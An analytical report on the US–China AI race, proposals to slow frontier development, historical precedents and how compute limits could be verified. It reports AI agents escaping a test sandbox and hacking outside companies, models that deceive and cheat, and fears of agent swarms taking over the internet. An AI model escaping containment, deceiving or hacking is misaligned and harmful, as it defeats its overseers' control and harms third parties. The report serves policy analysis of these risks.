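In patent races, which economists have long studied, firms tend to spend more in total than the invention requires, because the first inventor gets the exclusive right and the runner-up gets nothing. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million and each attempt costs $40 million. Two equally good firms each expect to gain $10 million (half of $100 million, minus the cost), so both enter. Together they spend $80 million on an invention that one of them could have made for $40 million. A third firm would expect to lose money, so it stays out. The extra spending may bring the invention sooner, and if the public benefits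 far more than the patent owner, even two firms may be too few. As in the AI models, a firm's spending depends on what it believes about its rivals. A firm that learns it is far behind may drop out, while firms that think they are level spend the most.

Frontier AI doesn't fit this pattern well, because developers aren't competing for one patent. Several companies sell similar models at the same time, the runner-up keeps its customers, and Google's patents on the transformer haven't stopped others from building one. OpenAI and Anthropic file very few patents. The incentive to overspend would come from something else, such as customers who always switch to the best model.

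The theory would fit much better if the first developer to reach a certain capability could keep everyone else from catching up. A model that greatly speeds up its owner's research might make that possible. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI will be transformative. Whether AI is a race in the economists' sense therefore depends on whether being first gives a lasting advantage, a question that is also central to the argument about China and the United States.

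### Whether the United States and China are racing

Some people think that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, will gain power that no rival can challenge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this idea through American policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake. The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that allied democracies scale up AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to advanced chips. Many officials in the Biden administration shared this view, and it helped motivate export controls on chips.

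Supporters can point to Chinese companies with similar ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, and DeepSeek's chief executive has spoken of building AGI. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop general AI.

Others accept that the US and China compete but think they want different things. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy rather than aim for AGI, and that Chinese developers concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and robots. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, similarly argues that Beijing is promoting cheap models that anyone can download, because the country with the most powerful model may not be the one that dominates. The Chinese government's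 "AI Plus" plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer.

Spending supports the view that China is not racing. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. But China's lower spending could reflect a shortage of chips and money as much as a lack of interest. If the shortage is the main reason, China might start racing as soon as it has enough chips.

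The evidence on computing power is mixed too. A state project to build AGI would need to centralise it, but Transformer reports no concerted effort by the Chinese government to do so. Osaji writes that the five-year plan centralises control over where companies build data centres. Both can be true, because the government can decide where data centres go without pooling their chips for one enormous model, though that control could make pooling easier.

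The American government doesn't have a single view of the race either. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring a race for "global dominance", yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has dismissed the idea that AGI is imminent. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. That is a contest for customers, much like the one Chan and Osaji say China is engaged in.

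A third group thinks that talk of a race could create one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind Transformer's article, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and the article warns that this belief could become self-fulfilling. If Americans believe that China is racing and restrict its access to chips, China may respond with a crash programme, which would then seem to confirm the Americans' belief.

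China's response to American chip restrictions is the best evidence for this. Chan, who supports some export controls, says the restrictions "sent shockwaves" through China's government and led it to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. He compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. But China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, so the controls accelerated an existing policy. The programme also doesn't show that China is racing to AGI, since China needs chips for cheap models and robots as well.

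The evidence that race talk affects safety policy is weaker. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the American plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. In the United States, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead. The first example is one person's remark, and the second shows how lobbyists argued but doesn't show that their argument decided the outcome.

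OpenAI provides an early example of how commercial interests can shape beliefs about China. In 2017 Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer.

The view that the United States and China have different goals seems the best description of Chinese government policy up to early 2026. But there can still be a race. American companies compete hard with each other whatever China does, and a government can race against a rival that isn't trying to beat it, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project once Germany had fallen behind. Whether a slowdown is feasible may depend more on what each government thinks the other is doing than on the other's real aims.

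### Whether news about a rival changes support for slowing down

People react more strongly to some signs of a rival's progress than to others. Within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that many were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Sacks used the same release to defend Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order on AI safety. Both men were responding to a product that anyone could try. By then, China had led in AI patent grants for several years without causing comparable alarm.

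Many Americans think China is ahead in AI. In a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Tests of the models show a small American lead. The survey doesn't show whether patents, cheap Chinese products or something else shaped these views.

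In Pew's results, the groups that believe most in a Chinese lead care least about American leadership. One might expect the reverse if that belief made people want to race.

| Group | Say China is more advanced | Say it is extremely or very important that the US leads |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
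| Women | 41% | 36% |

These groups differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show that believing in a Chinese lead makes people less competitive. It suggests that political outlook matters more than any estimate of who is ahead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. Among 2,000 Americans, those who knew more about AI placed more importance on American leadership, but they were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership. RAND interprets this to mean that worry about China comes from broader views of the country and has little to do with AI itself.

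People can want their country to lead in AI and also want limits on it. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), Change Research reports that most voters it polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if these might give China the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a campaign group for artists, which has its own interest in AI regulation. Stricter rules needn't amount to a slowdown, and neither poll tested whether people's views change when they learn something new about China.

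Testing that requires an experiment in which researchers give different information to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Zhang and Dafoe ran a related experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). Some participants read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and others read warnings that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. Most of the messages had little effect. One warning, which quoted Elon Musk, led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, while the message about staying ahead had no clear effect. The messages were arguments, not facts about China's strength, and Zhang and Dafoe called for research on how accurate information about the two countries' capabilities affects opinion.

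No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether patent counts or other measures of Chinese strength change support for slowing down. In a simple experiment, researchers would show one group China's share of AI patents, another group a comparison of the best models and a third group nothing. They would then ask every group separately about slowing down alone and slowing down together with China, because a belief that China is close might reduce support for the first and increase support for the second. Officials would be better subjects than the public, though harder to recruit.

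Leaders' statements only hint at what such an experiment would find. ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September 2026 Trump did so because he worried about losing America's edge over China, and that he said winning would help to deal with the risks. He argued against slowing down because he believed the United States was ahead, while people who cite Chinese patents argue against it because they believe China is. If politicians can reach the same conclusion from either belief, correcting the patent figures might change their arguments more than their policies.

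## Whether the leading AI powers could slow down together

On 30 November 2026, the heads of several American AI companies asked for limits on their industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a law that would slow the use of new models in AI research, and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei had first called for a slower pace eleven weeks earlier, and that no new laws had followed.

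Anthropic's own conduct shows why the companies want a law. Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has committed to only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep up with rivals. Anthropic does seem willing to slow down somewhat on its own, since it has also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

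### What the proposals would require

The mildest proposal is the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) gives the number of signatures as 1,324 and lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the letter but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter binds nobody. People could sign it even if they disagreed completely about when to slow down, which helps to explain why so many did.

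*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

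*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the waiting period. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Such a law would bind every frontier developer in the United States, including those that never asked for it, but none in China. Amodei wants the United States to hold safety talks with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

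Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These positions are compatible because a company can want a mechanism to exist without wanting to use it now.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than how fast it is developed. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. This would require a capability test that rival companies all accept.

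Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, have drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of what a large frontier run might use, and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models.

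The draft treaty also bans research that would make training more efficient, because a compute cap alone would weaken every year. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after four years a developer could do with 10^24 operations what had required 8 × 10^25. The research ban would prevent this, but it would also require governments to police ideas as well as hardware. The treaty would bind its members directly and put pressure on everyone else, since members could act against an outsider that tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

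### How much time a waiting period would buy

Amodei hopes pacing could provide "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested a waiting period in a published model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

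A simple calculation shows why. If a new model makes research *r* times as fast as its predecessor did, then

time lost per generation = wait × (1 − 1 ÷ *r*).

With *r* at 1.5, a 60-day wait loses 20 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. On those two assumptions, the totals are close to those from Gould and Bostock's far more detailed model.

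| Wait | Delay over six generations if all research stopped | Delay if research continues with the previous model | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days | 126 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days | — |

Even if development stopped completely during each 60-day wait, the pauses would total only about a year. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks development should stop altogether, compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

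American models probably lead Chinese ones by less than seven months. If the United States alone adopted a 60-day wait and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the estimated four-month delay would use up more than half of that lead. Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American models and depend partly on American-designed chips. Still, an American official who cares mainly about staying ahead could think the rule gives up far too much of the lead, even though Häggström considers the rule weak.

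### The case that a slowdown is feasible

Few parties would have to agree to a slowdown. A handful of companies in two countries build the most capable models, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes almost all the leading chips. At least for now, a treaty on frontier training would have to cover perhaps a dozen developers and the large data centres they use, far fewer than the power stations and cars that a treaty on carbon emissions has to cover.

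The companies that would lose most from a limit are asking for one, and their reasons became more concrete in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei, whose company had similar but milder incidents, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Such an accident would hurt both China and the United States, whichever country's model caused it.

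Amodei also explains how safety researchers could use the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now investigate those problems directly.

Many Americans also support a slowdown. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

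A slowdown doesn't require the two governments to trust or like each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests while preparing for war with each other. Those limits depended on a shared danger and a way to detect violations.

### The case against

The most basic objection to a coordinated slowdown is that each country gains by cheating, and gains more if AI speeds up AI research. A month of secret progress would then produce better research tools, which would speed up the next month's work. A country that discovered the cheating late might never catch up, so each country has a reason to cheat first. This objection is weaker if countries can detect a breach quickly.

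The number of parties will also grow. If the cost of training a given model falls threefold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years, which hundreds of companies could afford. Developers also release the weights of some capable models for anyone to download and modify. So even if today's leaders all kept to an agreement, others could still acquire a dangerous capability. But the agreement would delay the capability's first appearance, and others would usually acquire it later too.

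AI companies in the United States can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because that could violate antitrust law. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete on pollution controls. The carmakers had shared their patents on the equipment and, according to the government, agreed to install it only on common dates. They settled without admitting guilt. A safety motive is a poor defence, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that engineers could not justify a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that it protected the public. Rival companies are allowed to lobby together for a law, which is roughly what AI companies are now doing.

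Politics in Washington would make a slowdown difficult. The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia joined Trump to announce an accord under which companies will work with independent auditors and try to stop their systems from hacking into other systems. The accord does not limit the speed of development, and at the same event Trump repeated his support for rapidly expanding data centres. AI executives and investors are also large donors to a political committee aligned with him.

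A slowdown would postpone benefits as well as dangers. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI eventually prevented 10 million deaths a year, a delay of 126 days would lead to about 3.5 million more deaths. To offset those deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, counting only people alive today. That would seem clearly worthwhile to someone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks the extra time would help, but not to someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy.

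### Sacks's objection and the question of pace

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argues that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, but that these requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. A $20 million compliance programme, for instance, is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

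Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the laboratories to slow down on their own if they were worried. Amodei wants to keep liability but doubts that it is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Liability's obvious weakness is that no court can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe.

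Critics who want more regulation also make the charge of self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

Sacks's objection is strong against audits that apply to every model, though legislators could answer it by exempting small developers. It is a poor argument against the waiting period, which would burden only a company whose new model advances the frontier. Companies behind the leader could continue at full speed and gain on it. If Anthropic wanted protection from competitors, a pause would suit it much better as a leader, because a pause freezes the ranking.

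Other sceptics think the proposals address the wrong problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They would therefore put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient to AI's harms.

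This argument partly supports a slowdown, because if hospitals and companies need years to absorb the models they already have, they would lose very little by getting the next one four months later. But it also makes a slowdown less necessary, because society would have time to adapt to most harms anyway. The exception is an accident inside a developer's own computers, which doesn't depend on how fast anyone else adopts AI. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped during a test, before any customer was involved.

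### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement over a slowdown comes from people fearing different things. If a slowdown delayed the most dangerous models but let followers catch up, someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would consider it a success, while someone who mainly fears Chinese dominance would consider it a failure. They would still disagree even if they accepted the same forecast of how well the agreement would work.

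They also disagree about whether being first would give lasting power. If it would, a few months matter a great deal, and neither government should be expected to give them up on trust. If several countries will have similar models within a year whatever happens, a short delay gives up little and offers some protection. Amodei's position is awkward because he thinks the lead over authoritarian states is vital but also large enough to spare some time for precautions, particularly if the United States tightens its chip controls.

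Those controls are also disputed. By slowing China, they may give American developers more time to be careful. They also give Chinese officials a reason to see any American proposal as part of the same effort to hold China back. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but a government that wants both a deal and the controls will probably have to decide eventually which matters more.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

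Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. Afterwards, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except in their name for the technology, with "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese.

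*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's own statement didn't use it. This difference could mislead a reader. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told government agencies to replace it with "super intelligence", so the American text refers to an agreement about AI in general, not about machines that surpass people.

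Neither text defines an incident or specifies what each side would have to tell the other, and neither limits training, research or release. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes Trump as repeatedly dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and that China said in its account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

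The most specific result came a day later, and only from the American side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. The new commitment is broader but much less firm than the one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments put it in writing.

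The two governments have a channel for emergencies and a forum in which they could discuss a slowdown, but they have announced no negotiations on one. The best evidence that Beijing might be open to the subject is an essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. However, the essay does not set policy, and China also announced plans that month to speed up its own AI legislation, which requires no foreign agreement.

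Wider groups have produced more text but committed to less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the two leading countries, such an agreement can set an example, but it can't coordinate a slowdown among the leading powers.

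Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). British prime minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. A year is quick for a treaty, but Amodei had warned in September that AI swarms could become seriously dangerous within 6 to 12 months.

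### Fission research, 1939–40

People who think rivals can restrain a dangerous technology often cite nuclear physics, where one of the earliest attempts at restraint began with a patent. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and applied for a British patent on it in 1934, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. To keep the idea from Germany, in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret until it was published in 1949. Anyone who judged nuclear progress in the 1930s by published patents would have missed the most important one.

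After German chemists discovered fission, Szilard tried in February 1939 to persuade physicists in the United States and France to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published evidence in March and April that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Within days of the April paper, German physicists alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb. The Americans saw no point in holding back alone and published too.

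The plan needed every capable team to take part, but scientists win credit by publishing first, and nobody could make Joliot-Curie join. A year later, in 1940, conditions had changed and scientists did withhold their papers. Germany had conquered France, and the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review sensitive papers for American journals. Authors could have their submission dates recorded, so they didn't lose credit by waiting.

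The secrecy may have worked against Germany. Fermi's group did not publish its measurements of graphite, and the Germans, misled by impure samples, turned to scarce heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

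The Americans withheld their results because they wanted to build a bomb before Germany did, so this was also not a slowdown. The episode is therefore poor evidence that rivals can agree to hold back, though it does strongly suggest that a few journal editors can control what gets published.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists under Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of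 Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and could refuse money to anyone who ignored them.

The pause lasted only seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and had a planned end. Few laboratories knew the technique, and no company yet depended on it. Frontier AI differs in nearly all these respects. Its developers have large revenues and shareholders, and the press reports even a six-week delay at one of them.

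The patent record would not have shown this restraint, because the scientists stopped certain experiments but kept seeking patents. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and later earned more than $200 million from licences.

Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting. At about the same time, their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make biological weapons, although it had signed the 1972 treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Americans could not tell from the openness of the Soviet scientists at Asilomar what others were doing at home.

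### Limits on nuclear tests

Nuclear testing is the closest comparison, because the parties were hostile governments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections, while they negotiated. The halt lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, that it must have spent months preparing. The Americans resumed within weeks, but the Soviet Union had gained an advantage by preparing during the informal pause.

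Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled over inspections. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, but couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's violations without entering its territory. Underground tests remained legal.

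The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty largely held. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but the United States carried out more tests after it than before, nearly all of them underground. The treaty was easier to keep because it allowed underground tests, which let the arms race continue. France and China did not join, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

For AI, this suggests that the United States and China are most likely to agree to limit activities that each can already observe, and that such limits may leave much of the danger in place. A ban on very large training runs might shift the competition to more efficient algorithms, as the test ban moved explosions underground. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on research to prevent this, but governments would find that part of the proposal the hardest to check. A narrow agreement could still be worth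 having if it covered the activity most likely to cause an accident.

### What a patent lead implies

The same patent count can support several conclusions about a slowdown, depending on what else one assumes.

| Conclusion | How the count supports it | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should race | China is ahead, or soon will be | Patents track frontier capability, more speed would close the gap, and China wouldn't slow down in return |
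| The United States should seek a deal | A limit would stop China from pulling further ahead | China would accept a limit while it leads, and the limit would cover what it leads in |
| China can afford to slow down | It has a margin to spare | The patent lead is also a lead in frontier models |
| The count should change nothing | It mostly reflects incentives to file, or inventions for the home market | Other evidence is a better guide to capability |

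ITIF has used China's rise in patents to argue for a more competitive American policy. People could use the count just as easily to make the other arguments, but they do so less often. One reason may be that those who publicise the figures, in Beijing and Washington, mostly want more investment in technology.

The racing argument's first premise is doubtful, since tests of actual models put the United States slightly ahead. The two bargaining arguments have a different problem, which is that a slowdown would limit frontier training or research, while China's patents mostly cover other work. A cap on training wouldn't stop State Grid from patenting or using software for power lines. China would therefore give up little of what the patent count measures, while the United States would give up more, because its advantage is in the large models and computing power that a cap would restrict.

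That could make a deal more attractive to China, and less attractive to the United States, than the patent tables suggest. An American negotiator might suspect that China wanted the cap in order to catch up. A Chinese negotiator might reply that a freeze would preserve an American lead of a few months, backed by far more chips. Neither would need to mention patents, because both arguments are about models and chips.

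China's patents also give it little legal leverage, because Chinese applicants file mostly at home and a Chinese patent has no force in the United States. China could use them to threaten American companies that sell or operate in China, but many of the leading American AI services aren't available there.

None of these arguments works, whatever the size of the patent lead. A ratio of 3 to 1 or 11 to 1 doesn't show whether China has the better models, and there is no accepted way to convert a patent ratio into months of progress. Negotiators would need an estimate in months because a waiting period or a training cap would delay each side.

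## How a slowdown could be verified and what patent data could add

A government that slows its own AI developers will want to verify that its rival has done the same. Most proposals for doing this start with chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them, in buildings that draw a lot of electricity, while the code and data fit on a few hard drives.

### What inspectors would have to detect

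*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers used their declared chips as they said, that this use followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A violator needs to evade only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. If three of them would catch a violation 95% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time, a violator who exploits the fourth has about a 30% chance of being caught.

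Verifying a cap on training runs requires all four checks. A waiting period also requires inspectors to see how a company uses a finished model internally. A ban on particular research is even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

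Inspectors also have to be quick. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so the later the follower resumes work, the faster it can catch up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. From month 18.9, when catching up takes less than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. These numbers come from an invented scenario and don't carry over to real agreements, but the general point that evidence arriving a year late may be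 useless does.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

A chip inventory records who owns each AI chip and where it is. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on training, included monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Because one Taiwanese company makes almost all the leading chips, inspectors could count new ones at the source. They would have more trouble counting chips that were smuggled or sold before the count began.

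Some arithmetic shows how complete the inventory would have to be. The number of chips needed for a training run is

operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds).

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that speed for 90 days, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips. The world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, so an inventory that missed 0.2% of them could miss enough for such a run. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

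Intelligence agencies can use satellites to look for data centres without the other side's permission. The images show construction, cooling equipment and power lines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, discusses detection of sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a single analysis, and researchers have hardly studied what happens when the owner tries to hide the site. A site of that size would need around 14 megawatts, if each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and an ordinary factory can use as much. Satellite images also don't show whether a data centre is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues therefore treat them as a supplement to stronger methods.

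### Checking what the chips did

Under most proposals, developers would report their large training runs confidentially, and inspectors would check the reports. In Shavit's design, software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer keeps enough records to show how the training run produced that snapshot. An inspector can then pick a random stretch of the run, repeat it from one saved point to the next, and see whether the results match.

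If a developer has falsified a share *f* of the stretches and the inspector repeats *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% of the stretches are falsified and inspectors repeat 60 chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is about 95%. The formula assumes that a false stretch fails the test, but a developer could try to pass by designing data that reproduce the expected results. The formula also doesn't cover runs that the developer never reported. Inspectors could look for those by attaching power meters to the servers, or devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and checking that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.

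The hardware needed to verify a slowdown isn't ready. Baker and colleagues outline plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, which both countries have inspected, where computers can check sensitive information without revealing it. Their conclusion is more encouraging because they made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites. Still, five years is a long time for a slowdown that some people want to start now.

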